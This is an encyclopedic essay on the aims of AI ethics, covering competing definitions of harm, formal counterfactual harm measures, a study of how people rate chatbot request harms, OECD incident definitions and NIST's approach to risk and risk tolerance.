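# The aims of AI ethics: preventing harm to individuals, groups and society, and mitigating the new risks of AI

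## What AI ethics is and what it sets out to do

AI ethics is the study of how people should design and use artificial intelligence (AI), and the practice of acting on the answers. Philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists, civil servants and company staff work in it. Its usual stated aims are to prevent the harm that AI systems do to individuals, groups and society, and to mitigate risks that earlier technologies did not pose. Much of this wording is open to dispute, as is the name of the field.

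Ethical concern about computing goes back to the early days of digital machines, according to *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*. The field called AI ethics is much younger. The philosopher Vincent Müller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026), dates the first publications on robot and machine ethics to the early 2000s and the first conference on AI ethics to 2012. Müller thinks more literature has probably appeared since early 2020 than in all the years before, and doubts that the field has a settled scope, method or canon yet.

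### AI systems, machine learning and agents

There is no generally agreed definition of AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* defines it roughly as the use of machines to do things that would normally require human intelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), more exactly defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

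There are two broad ways to build an AI system. In the older one, a programmer writes the rules. To filter junk mail, the programmer might list suspicious words and tell the computer to discard any message that contains three of them. In the newer one, machine learning, engineers collect messages that people have already marked as junk or not junk, then run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until its output matches the marks. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), calls the examples the training sample, the procedure the training engine and the result the learned model. Machine learning displaced hand-written rules in most of AI during the 2010s. Since about 2020, its best-known products have been large language models, which generate text.

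Ratti also separates a system's task from its goal. The task is the output itself, such as the category assigned to a loan applicant's profile. The goal is the real-world effect the output serves, such as a decision on the mortgage. The harm to the applicant, such as losing a house, comes from the decision, so the same model can be harmless in one use and harmful in another.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting through software or machines, with little human direction. Müller gives the classic sequence as sense, model, plan, act. The agent takes in information, forms a picture of the situation, works out what to do and does it. A mail filter only sorts a message, whereas an agent clearing someone's inbox might read the message, look up a flight, pay for it and send the reply. A mistake along the way can take effect before anyone sees it.

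### What the field is for

Leslie (2019) defines AI ethics as a set of values, principles and techniques that apply widely accepted standards of right and wrong to the development and use of AI. The definition comes from *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for British civil servants published by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to Leslie, the field emerged largely as a response to harms to individuals and society caused by the misuse, abuse, poor design and unintended consequences of AI. Leslie sorts these harms into six kinds.

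| Kind of harm | How it comes about, according to Leslie |
| --- | --- |
| Bias and discrimination | Systems learn from unequal societies and repeat or amplify the inequality; designers build in their own preconceptions; the data represent some people badly |
| Denial of individual autonomy, recourse and rights | So many people share in making and running a system that those it affects may find nobody to hold accountable |
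| Non-transparent, unexplainable or unjustifiable outcomes | The model relies on correlations too complex for a human to interpret, which may conceal discrimination in the data |
| Invasions of privacy | Developers take personal data without proper consent; systems in use target, profile or nudge people without their knowledge |
| Isolation and disintegration of social connection | Automation reduces contact between people; personalisation limits their exposure to other views |
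| Unreliable, unsafe or poor-quality outcomes | Careless handling of data, negligent design or questionable deployment injures people, wastes public money and undermines trust |

The list is useful to a project team, which can go through it row by row, but it is uneven as a theory of harm. An invasion of privacy happens to a person, while an unexplainable outcome may leave the person no worse off, and Leslie accepts that the lack of an explanation does not matter in some uses. The unevenness partly reflects the two traditions from which Leslie draws the field's moral vocabulary. Bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences, mostly protects the interests and wellbeing of individuals. Human rights discourse concerns what everyone is due under the law, whether or not a breach makes anyone's life worse.

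Other descriptions of the field don't centre on harm. *A high-level overview of AI ethics* (Kazim and Koshiyama, 2021) treats it as a young branch of digital ethics, which deals with concerns about new digital technologies, and traces its rise to growing concern about AI's impact. Holistic AI, an AI governance company, credits the article in its glossary and describes the impact as psychological, social and political. An impact can be good or bad, so this wording leaves room for benefits, which Leslie's list of harms omits. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI goes further by defining the field as the study of which ways of building and using AI would be best and which goods are at stake in the choice, including welfare, justice, knowledge, autonomy and human connectedness. On that definition, the field must also work out which decisions people should keep even where a machine could make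 them.

Müller also differs from Leslie in holding that a problem belongs to ethics only if it is unclear what the ethical course is in the particular case. This excludes fraud and murder, since everybody knows they are wrong. Müller still includes the question of where AI makes such acts easier, as when a language model helps someone hack a database or impersonate another person. Leslie's phrase "widely accepted standards" implies nearly the opposite view, that the standards are mostly in place and the work is to get project teams to meet them.

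A public agency that buys a system for detecting benefit fraud and never checks whether the data are accurate is negligent. Leslie's guide aims to prevent this kind of failure, but the case raises no philosophical puzzle. If a hospital can choose between a slightly more accurate diagnostic model and one whose reasoning doctors can follow, however, it is unclear what the hospital ought to do, so the case easily meets Müller's test.

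### Finding out what is right, and bringing it about

Much of this disagreement goes away once we distinguish two senses of "aim". An inquiry aims to answer a question, while a practice aims to produce an outcome. Medicine includes both. A researcher who discovers the cause of a disease has succeeded as an inquirer even if nobody is cured, but a vaccination campaign that reaches nobody has failed even if the science behind it is good. According to *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, most ethics tries to answer the question of what one should do or how one should live. Among the main schools, some look for rules and duties, some weigh consequences, and some ask what a person of good character would do.

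Preventing harm is a practical aim. It presupposes at least a rough answer to what harm is and which harms matter most, and those are questions for ethical inquiry. Müller describes the field as having both aims, to find out what AI should be like and to provide guidance for good design and use. The balance between these aims has shifted. Early debate concentrated on which high-level principles should guide AI. After a wave of ethical guidelines, according to *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, criticism of principles grew and attention moved to implementation.

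Ratti divides the field more finely, by what its practitioners actually do, and finds three activities under the one name.

*Ethics and AI* compares a system's tasks and goals with moral and political commitments that exist independently of it, such as human rights. Its practitioners ask whether people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision, or who is accountable for one. They need to know law and moral or political philosophy, but need only a basic grasp of the technology because they don't examine how the system works internally.

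*Ethics in AI* treats unfair or intrusive outputs as design failures that engineers can correct by changing the training data, the measures of success or the model itself. For example, differential privacy adds carefully measured random noise to a database's answers, so that nobody can work out from them whether the database contains a particular person's record. Ratti adds that this work often takes place inside companies, so practitioners also need to know how to persuade colleagues to accept constraints that may reduce profit.

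*Ethics of AI* studies how AI systems and the shared practices around them, such as medicine, science or teaching, shape each other. Ratti gives the example of a bicycle, which can expand what a person is able to do far more in the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, than in the Amazon forest. Inspecting the bicycle alone would not reveal this difference. Similarly, the effect of text-generating AI on students' intellectual skills depends on both the model and how universities teach and assess them.

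A lawyer, an engineer and a sociologist could each do good work on an AI system for mortgage decisions and still miss problems the others saw. The lawyer might argue that refused applicants are entitled to reasons. The engineer might retrain the model so that its error rates are closer across groups. The sociologist might observe the bank's staff and find that loan officers have stopped using their own judgement.

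Ratti uses the division to defend the field against some of its critics. For instance, critics who complain that ethical principles are too vague to apply are faulting ethics and AI for not doing the work of ethics in AI. Ratti argues that a community weighs principles and then turns them into specific standards, much as it does with a constitution. This defence is fair to the philosophers who write the principles, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to prevent harm, because principles can do that only if someone turns them into standards. Ratti leans towards a division of labour in which one group sets the commitments and another builds them in, but does not settle how the three kinds of work relate.

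### Where the field ends

AI ethics overlaps with three other fields. AI safety is research on preventing AI accidents, misuse and catastrophe. Müller regards it as closely related to AI ethics but not identical, partly because some ethical considerations do not depend on consequences. AI policy is the work of making the laws, standards and institutions that govern AI. Machine ethics is the study of whether and how a machine could make ethical decisions itself.

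It is harder to separate AI ethics from the rest of ethics. In *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, Lily Frank and Michał Klincewicz compare AI to the electricity that powers hospital ventilators. When doctors should switch off a ventilator is a painful moral question, but nobody would assign it to a discipline called "electricity ethics". Likewise, if it is wrong to predict which offenders will commit new crimes and to treat them accordingly, it is wrong whether the prediction comes from machine learning or from a toy fortune-telling ball. Frank and Klincewicz conclude that AI ethicists should first argue that their subject is an ethical issue and that it is of special concern for AI ethics. Otherwise, research money and public attention go to AI when the underlying problem is in policing, labour markets or the distribution of health care.

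Lambrecht and Moreno, writing in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, count a research question as AI ethics if it is novel, or if it applies existing ethics and has gained new importance through the development of AI. A more sceptical essay in *Public Seminar* (2024) describes AI ethics as a mix of perspectives rather than a distinct field. It suggests that even the word "ethics" may mislead, since many of the concerns are about justice and social value, and different parties have shaped the label to suit their own interests.

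This dispute matters more for mitigating new risks than for preventing harm. Someone who loses a benefit payment through a faulty system has the same complaint whichever discipline it falls under, so harm prevention doesn't need a precise definition of the field. Mitigating new risks requires some account of what AI has changed, whether that is a new kind of danger or what the philosopher James Moor called a policy vacuum, where technology has made an action possible and no rule yet covers it.

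### Individuals, groups and society

AI ethics is usually described as aiming to prevent harm at three levels. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. Group harm falls on people because they belong to a group, or because a system has sorted them into one. Societal harm damages interests that everyone shares, such as fair elections, public trust or the rule of law. One system can cause all three. A mortgage model harms an individual if it wrongly refuses a particular applicant, and it harms a group if it refuses people from one neighbourhood more often than their finances warrant. If most lenders use the model and nobody can contest the results, the public may no longer have good reason to trust lenders at all. A single applicant's file can reveal the individual harm, but detecting the group harm requires comparing many files.

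*Framing Risk* (2023), the opening part of NIST's voluntary framework for organisations that build or use AI, lists individuals, groups and society among those AI can harm, and adds communities, organisations, the environment and the planet. It notes that the communities at risk are not always users of the system. Including organisations makes sense in a document for managers, who have to think about their own security and data. Including the environment and the planet is a larger change, because a scheme limited to individuals, groups and society covers environmental damage only through its effects on people. The computing behind AI uses a great deal of energy, which NIST counts among the risks AI shares with other software.

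What belongs on such a list is partly a political question. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. Those topics mainly concern harm to society, groups and the planet rather than to a single identifiable person. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

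## What counts as harm

In its plainest sense, harm is an effect that leaves someone or something worse off. The comparison is difficult because a person can be worse off than before, than they would otherwise have been, or than anyone ought to be. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) complains that there is still no agreed list of harms and that people rarely define the word precisely.

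*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a case in which whether a patient was harmed depends on which outcome the patient's death is compared with. A hospital uses an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall. The system overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have spotted the tumour. The family compares the death with what a doctor would have achieved. The hospital answers that using the system was the best policy, so the fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy. Even if they agreed on every fact, they could still dispute whether the hospital harmed the patient.

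### The main accounts

On the counterfactual account, an event harms a person overall if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this as a comparison between how the person actually fares and how they fare in the most similar possible world where the event does not happen. Suppose a mortgage model refuses an applicant. The refusal harmed them if they would otherwise have bought a house and kept up the payments, but benefited them if they would have defaulted and lost their savings, regardless of whether the lender behaved badly.

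The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg wanted an account of harm that legislators could use to decide what they may rightly forbid. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he tied harm to interests, wrongdoing and rights. An interest is a component of a person's good, such as health or a livelihood. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) lists the conditions from one of Feinberg's articles. Someone must act, or fail to act, with intent, recklessness or negligence, and without excuse or justification. The conduct must also set back another person's interests and violate their rights. Feinberg then adds the counterfactual test, so his account is mostly a stricter version of the counterfactual one. Applying it to the mortgage model means examining the conduct of the people behind the model, such as a developer who ignored a known error, because Feinberg held that only people can "invade" an interest.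 If everyone took proper care and the model still got it wrong, the applicant is harmed only in the ordinary sense in which an earthquake does harm.

On a non-comparative account, whether an action harms someone does not depend on what would otherwise have happened. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, argues that an action harms a person if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity. On this view, a surgical robot that damages a nerve harms the patient even if the patient would have died without the operation. Being refused a mortgage is not one of these bad states, although it might lead to one. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, discusses Seana Shiffrin's broader version, in which a harm is a condition that clashes severely with the person's will. That could include living under a decision the person cannot contest.

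Perry prefers a historical test, under which harm must leave someone worse off than they were before. Under this test, a system that wrongly stops a pension harms the pensioner, but one that wrongly refuses a first application may not harm anyone.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a recruitment tool puts too much weight on gaps in employment and rejects an applicant because of one. A recruiter would otherwise have rejected the applicant for the same bad reason. On the counterfactual account, the tool did no harm, because the applicant would have been no better off without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced.

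Perry cites a 1927 Wisconsin case in which two separate fires joined and burned down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so on the counterfactual test neither fire-starter harmed the owner. The historical test gives a better answer, since the owner had a house before the fires and none afterwards. But it does not help the job applicant, who had no job to begin with. Feinberg noticed the same gap in a story about a beauty contestant. One gang abducts her before a contest she would have won, but a rival gang would have abducted her if the first had not. Feinberg thought it obvious that the gang harmed her, though she was not worse off on either test.

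This matters for AI because models that learn from past decisions tend to repeat them. If pre-emption removed the harm, a firm with biased recruiters could defend a biased tool by using its own record to show that the recruiters would have rejected the same applicants. Hanna defends the counterfactual account by distinguishing overall harm from harm in some respect. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* instead revises the account to prioritize the alternatives relevant to the situation. Even if neither response works, the applicant can complain that the tool judged them by a bad criterion, but they would be complaining of being wronged rather than harmed.

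The counterfactual account has the opposite problem with failures to benefit, because it counts too many of them as harms. If a hospital owns a tool for detecting eye disease early but decides not to use it, and a patient goes blind, the account implies that the decision harmed the patient, who would have been better off with the tool. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) includes the stock example of Batman not giving Robin a set of golf clubs. By the same reasoning, Batman harms Robin, which seems absurd.

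Hanna thinks the idea that preventing a benefit can be a harm is less absurd than it looks. If a thief steals medicine on its way to a patient, who then dies, the thief has harmed the patient purely by preventing a benefit. If the Joker talks Batman out of giving Robin a gift, Robin also loses a benefit, and Hanna counts both the Joker's persuasion and Batman's change of mind as small harms.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the ordinary distinction between harming and failing to benefit by varying what an action is compared with. Suppose a patient dies after a doctor withholds a treatment that clinical guidelines require, and a bystander with no duty of care also does nothing. The doctor harmed the patient, because the doctor's conduct is compared with giving the required treatment, whereas the bystander only failed to help. By the same reasoning, withholding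 the eye-disease tool could change from a failure to benefit into a harm once most hospitals use such tools, even if nothing changes in this hospital or in its patients' outcomes. This roughly matches how people talk about medical care, but it makes harm depend on custom and duty as well as on welfare.

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem concerns people who would not have existed but for the act that seems to harm them. *Wrongful Life* (McMahan, 1997) describes a case in which a physician screens a couple negligently and they conceive a disabled child. With proper screening, they would have conceived a different child, from a different egg and sperm. If the disabled child's life is worth living, the negligence was not worse for that child. The same would be true of a couple who relied on a faulty AI screening tool, and of any policy big enough to change who meets whom and when they have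 children. The problem therefore affects most claims about harm to distant generations.

Harman says that the child is harmed because the act caused a bad state. The good things in the child's life do not excuse the act, since the alternative would have given another child similar benefits without the harm. On this view, a surgeon who removes an appendix also harms the patient. Harman accepts this and says that the reasons for operating outweigh the harm. Richens and colleagues object that the list of bad states is incomplete, because someone who steals half a lottery jackpot harms the winner, although having the other half is not a bad state to be in. This is a fair objection to using the list as a full definition, but Harman offers it only as a set of clear cases.

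The last case is a harm that the victim never learns about. Suppose a platform's model shows an advertisement for a well-paid engineering job mostly to men, and a woman who would have got the job never sees it. Classical utilitarians hold that only experiences matter. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains that, for them, a thwarted desire does not harm a person who never finds out about it. Preference utilitarians disagree. The dispute matters less here because the woman has less money and feels the effects of that, even though she doesn't know the cause.

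It is harder to establish whether she would have applied, got through the interview and liked the job. Adam Wingårdh, in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off nor true that they would not. If so, the counterfactual account fails in ordinary cases as well as exotic ones. A natural reply is to consider her chances of being better off, which the formal definitions of harm allow.

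### Formal definitions

Richens and colleagues wanted a definition that an AI system could use when choosing what to do. It needs a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how actions and background factors produce outcomes. It also needs a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is for the person, and a default action to compare with. The harm of an action is then

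expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

The "max" sets cases in which the default would have been worse to zero, so they cannot cancel out the harm. Benefit uses the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. On average, 20 of every 100 patients die under either treatment.

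| | The 50 who would recover untreated | The 50 who would die untreated | Total recoveries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment 1 | 50 recover | 30 recover, 20 die | 80 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 recover, 10 die | 40 recover, 10 die | 80 |

Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, so a system that considers only recoveries would rank them equally. But treatment 2 kills 10 in every 100 patients who would have lived if the doctor had done nothing. If recovery counts as 1, death counts as 0 and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is the improvement over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the improvement over the default. An agent that gives extra weight to harm will therefore choose treatment 1.

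The figure of 10 patients depends on the assumption that the allergy is equally common among those who would have recovered anyway and those who would not. If only patients who were going to die had the allergy, treatment 2 would do no harm in this sense. If only patients who were going to recover had it, 20 in 100 would die because of the treatment. The recovery rates would be the same in each case, and a trial can't directly show which case is true because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The main practical weakness of the definition is that somebody has to supply the causal model.

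Richens and colleagues also show that the problem extends beyond this disease. Under fairly mild conditions, any objective that scores only actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment, even if the system retrains in that environment. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found a slightly lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2%.

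*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a similar idea to AI that assists experts. It compares the expert using the system with the expert working alone, so the system can do harm only in cases the expert would have got right without it. The designer sets a limit on the average harm and looks for settings that stay below it. This measure counts cases like the missed tumour, which an improvement in overall accuracy would hide.

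Beckers and colleagues object to the default action. A doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a medicine, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula compares the action with itself and finds no harm. They use a default utility instead, which is a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

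- the outcome is worse for the person than the default utility;
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not have turned out even worse.

Their test of causation deals with pre-emption by allowing some facts to stay as they actually were while the event is changed. In the recruitment case, the recruiter never rejected the applicant, because the tool had already done so. With that fact held fixed and the tool's rejection removed, the applicant gets through. The tool therefore caused the outcome, and whether it also did harm depends on what the applicant could reasonably expect.

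Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Because the system's standard allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, the car doesn't alert him and instead steers into the safety fence, injuring him. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him, but not strictly, because the alternative was worse. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, since he could have swerved in time. If alerting him was a real option and he could have avoided the crash, the harm was strict. The definition narrows the dispute to which options the manufacturer should have built in, but doesn't settle who is right.

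Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that for the allergic reaction it should be "no treatment". They also give a counterexample in which an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper shoots the soldier, but a second sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. The soldier dies either way, yet if we hold fixed that the second sniper did not fire, we can conclude that the officer harmed him. That conclusion looks wrong, although the same method of holding facts fixed gave the right answer about the recruitment tool.

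Neither definition specifies which default to use, and the choice can reverse which option is less harmful. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers and colleagues, compares a safe option, which leaves a patient at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a gamble between full health (1) and the worst outcome (0). Suppose the gamble fails 20% of the time. If the default is full health, the expected harm is 0.5 for the safe option and 0.2 for the gamble. If the default is 0.5, the expected harm is 0 for the safe option and 0.1 for the gamble.

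The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with more coherent concepts. The formal work does not really refute him, because so much still depends on judgement, but it makes those judgements explicit. This helps developers, who choose a default whether or not they notice.

### Harm without wrong, and wrong without harm

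A wrong is a breach of what one person owes another. Feinberg's definition requires both a setback and a wrong, but a person can suffer a setback without being wronged. A translator who loses clients to machine translation is worse off, but the clients did not owe the translator their business. Whether the developer wronged the translator in obtaining the text that trained the software is a separate question. A careful doctor whose treatment causes an unforeseeable reaction has likewise harmed the patient without wronging them. Perry argues that fault may be necessary for blame or legal liability, but not for harm.

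An employer can wrong its staff without harming them. For example, it might secretly use an AI system to read their private messages, find nothing of interest, delete everything and never act on what it read. If nobody finds out, the staff are no poorer, sicker or unhappier than they would have been, but the employer has still wronged them by taking information it had no right to. One could argue that privacy is itself part of a person's good, so losing it is always a harm. This is defensible, but if every breach of a right counts as a harm, calling a breach harmful adds nothing to saying that it violates a right.

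Hanna thinks people often call an act harmful merely because they disapprove of it. Hanna quotes Bradley's observation that a falling boulder harms a person in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it. This seems right for preventing harm, because a safety team should care about a dangerous fault even if nobody is to blame for it. Feinberg's narrower notion suits a legislator deciding what to punish.

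### How far people agree

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary people judge harm. They took 5,692 possible chatbot requests and had a language model write eleven versions of each, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. From these they selected 150, favouring borderline ones. A hundred people in the United States then each rated all 150 on a scale from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with trafficking children).

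Average ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59). Raters disagreed most about requests from just below the middle of the range to well above it. The content of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. People gave higher ratings to requests involving direct dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower ratings to those involving psychological or social harm. The raters' traits explained about 2% of the variation, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People with more experience of abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones.

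Traits explained little of the variation in ratings, partly because the requests ranged so widely that they left less of it for differences between people to explain. Still, a person's previous ratings helped GPT-5 predict their other ratings. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.5 points out of 100 when it was given examples of that person's ratings, compared with 25.6 when it was given only group averages.

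Because Li and colleagues chose requests likely to divide people, their results can't show how often people disagree about harm in general. All the raters were in one country, and they judged requests rather than outcomes. A high rating might mean that the rater thought harm was likely, thought it would be severe, or disapproved of the request. The study does show that a single harm score for a borderline request hides differences of opinion.

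### A working definition

People who keep records of AI failures need a working definition of harm, even while philosophers disagree about one. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions for this purpose. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms that count are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a chatbot's recommendation of a dangerous dose of a medicine is a hazard if a pharmacist notices in time, but an incident if a patient takes the dose and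 falls ill.

A list like this resolves several of the hard cases. It includes violations of rights, so the employer's secret surveillance can count as an incident even though it left nobody worse off. The recruitment tool's rejection also counts if it was unlawful discrimination, whatever the recruiter would have done. Khan and Prithula go much further, with a taxonomy of more than 66 types of harm and a definition that covers any adverse effect on individuals, groups, systems or environments. The OECD's wording is less help with the unused eye-disease tool, because it covers the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, not a decision against using one. A register built on that wording would omit patients who went blind because a hospital didn't use a diagnostic tool, even though it would record patients injured by one.

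## Risk, prevention and mitigation

Much of AI ethics deals with the stage before anyone knows whether a system will hurt people, whereas an incident register records harm after it has happened. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) defines harms as negative impacts that have occurred, and risks as uncertain future ones, estimated by their likelihood and severity.

NIST defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The consequences can be good or bad, but where they are bad, risk depends on how much harm the event would do and how likely it is. NIST doesn't say how to combine the two. The usual method is to multiply them:

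expected harm = probability of the event × magnitude of the harm.

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to look for fraud among 100,000 families. Each year it wrongly stops the payments of 1 family in 100, and each of those families loses €2,000 before the agency corrects the mistake. The expected loss is 100,000 × 0.01 × €2,000, or €2 million a year. A second model makes the mistake with only 1 family in 10,000, but it also triggers a demand for years of repayments, which costs the family €200,000. The expected loss is again €2 million, but many people would think the second model is worse because it ruins ten families, while the first leaves 1,000 short of money for a while.

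Multiplying also requires a well-founded probability. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for cases where people can calculate the odds, as with dice or a long accident record, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. The agency can estimate its rate of wrongful stops by checking a sample of old decisions. It has no comparable way to estimate the chance that families will become afraid to claim benefits, or that another department will take over the model for a purpose nobody has foreseen. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating such decisions as if the odds were known, as they are in a casino.

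NIST's definition doesn't exclude uncertainty in Knight's sense, and NIST lists reasons why AI risks are hard to measure. A system may behave differently in use than in the laboratory, its workings may be opaque, and the company that deploys it may know little about how the developer tested it. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk doesn't show that it is high or low.

Severity is hard to measure too. Vei and colleagues report that the curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, often give the same incident different severity ratings. They propose ranking harms instead of scoring them, so that an assessor only has to judge which of two harms is worse. This avoids false precision when the scores would be guesses. But an assessor can't multiply a rank by a probability, so the agency can't tell from ranks alone whether ten ruined families are worse than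 1,000 families in temporary difficulty.

### Preventing, mitigating and compensating

Vei and colleagues mention a real case that resembles the fraud example, in which the Dutch authorities wrongly concluded that thousands of families were defrauding the childcare benefits system. An agency can act at several points to avoid a similar mistake.

A benefits agency can prevent its fraud model from wrongly stopping families' payments by not using the model, or by using it only to find families who are owed more money. If it keeps using the model to detect fraud, it can mitigate the harm. Correcting out-of-date income records makes wrongful stops less likely, while continuing to pay families during an investigation and hearing appeals within days makes mistakes less severe. If these measures halve both the error rate and the average loss per mistake, the expected loss falls from €2 million to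 €500,000.

Once a family has lost money, the agency can return the payments with interest and cover debts the family ran up in the meantime. Such compensation works fairly well for lost money, badly for an eviction or a broken marriage, and not at all for a death. A duty to compensate may also mitigate future harm by making the agency more careful.

Whether a measure counts as prevention or mitigation depends partly on whose perspective one takes. If an agency's errors would cause 1,000 families to lose money and it halves the error rate, it prevents the harm completely for 500 of them. The other 500 still lose money, so from the agency's perspective it has only mitigated the risk. NIST calls the risk that remains after such measures residual risk, and wants providers to document it, partly so that users know what they might be exposed to.

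Removing an AI system to prevent harm can cause other harm. If an agency stops using a model to detect fraud, caseworkers will do the work instead, and they may wrongly stop more payments than the model did. NIST says that assessing a system meant to assist or replace people requires some human baseline for comparison, though it admits that this is hard to establish when machines perform the task differently.

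### How much risk to accept

NIST thinks trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive. No organisation can remove every failure, and one that expects to may use its money and staff poorly. If the welfare agency spends months removing the last errors from a tool that sorts incoming letters, it has less time for the model that stops payments. NIST advises putting the most urgent and thorough work into the highest risks. It also says organisations should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risk if severe harm is already happening, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present.

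NIST does not specify how much risk is acceptable below that limit. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and says that this varies with the law, the industry and the use of the system. Where no established guidelines exist, NIST says organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also acknowledges that in some contexts nobody may know how to set a tolerance, in which case a risk management framework may not be ready to use.

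There is a good case for this restraint. A threshold suitable for a film recommender would be reckless for a surgical robot, and a technical agency writing voluntary guidance has no mandate to decide how many wrongful refusals a society should tolerate. But the phrase "readiness to bear" is awkward when people outside the organisation bear most of the risk. The welfare agency gets the savings while families have their payments stopped, so a risk tolerance that seems reasonable to the agency may seem quite different to someone who relies on the money for rent.

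### Whether a risk can wrong someone it never harms

Suppose a company tests a self-driving car on a public street, knowing that its brakes fail on one trip in a thousand. The car passes a pedestrian, the brakes work, and the pedestrian never learns about the fault. It is natural to think that the company has still wronged the pedestrian. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a claim against others not to expose them to serious danger without a good reason.
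2. Whether someone respects this claim depends on what they do and what they could have known at the time, and luck afterwards doesn't change it.
3. The company exposed the pedestrian to serious danger, and saving the cost of a repair is not a good reason.
4. So the company wronged the pedestrian, even though the brakes held.

The second step is the most open to dispute. One argument for it compares two companies that send out cars with the same fault, where only one company's car hits somebody. If wronging someone depended on the result, only that company would have wronged anyone, although both did the same thing with the same knowledge. Neither company could then have known beforehand whether it was about to wrong someone.

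The objection is that the pedestrian suffered no injury, fear or loss and is no worse off, so on the counterfactual account there was no harm. Perry, who defends the historical test of harm, has also argued that exposing someone to a risk does not in itself harm them, partly because a probability often reflects how little the observer knows. If the brakes were in fact going to hold on that trip, the "one in a thousand" describes our ignorance, and it is hard to see how that could damage the pedestrian's interests. A practical worry is that driving to work or lighting a stove in a block of flats also puts other people at some risk. If every risk wrongs someone, hardly anyone can get through a day without wronging people.

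Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that being exposed to risk is itself a way of being worse off. Comparing safety to a lottery ticket helps make this plausible. Someone who steals a ticket before the draw takes something valuable, even if the ticket later loses, and good odds of staying alive seem valuable in a similar way. But a ticket has a price because people can sell it, and nobody can sell their chance of not being hit by a car.

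John Oberdiek argues that the person loses freedom. On his view, imposing a risk takes away safe options, much as setting traps in a field takes away the option of crossing it safely, even if the walker misses them all. The pedestrian wanted to walk down a safe street, and the company made that impossible. This view does not require us to find a material loss, but it does require us to care about the loss of an option the person believed they still had.

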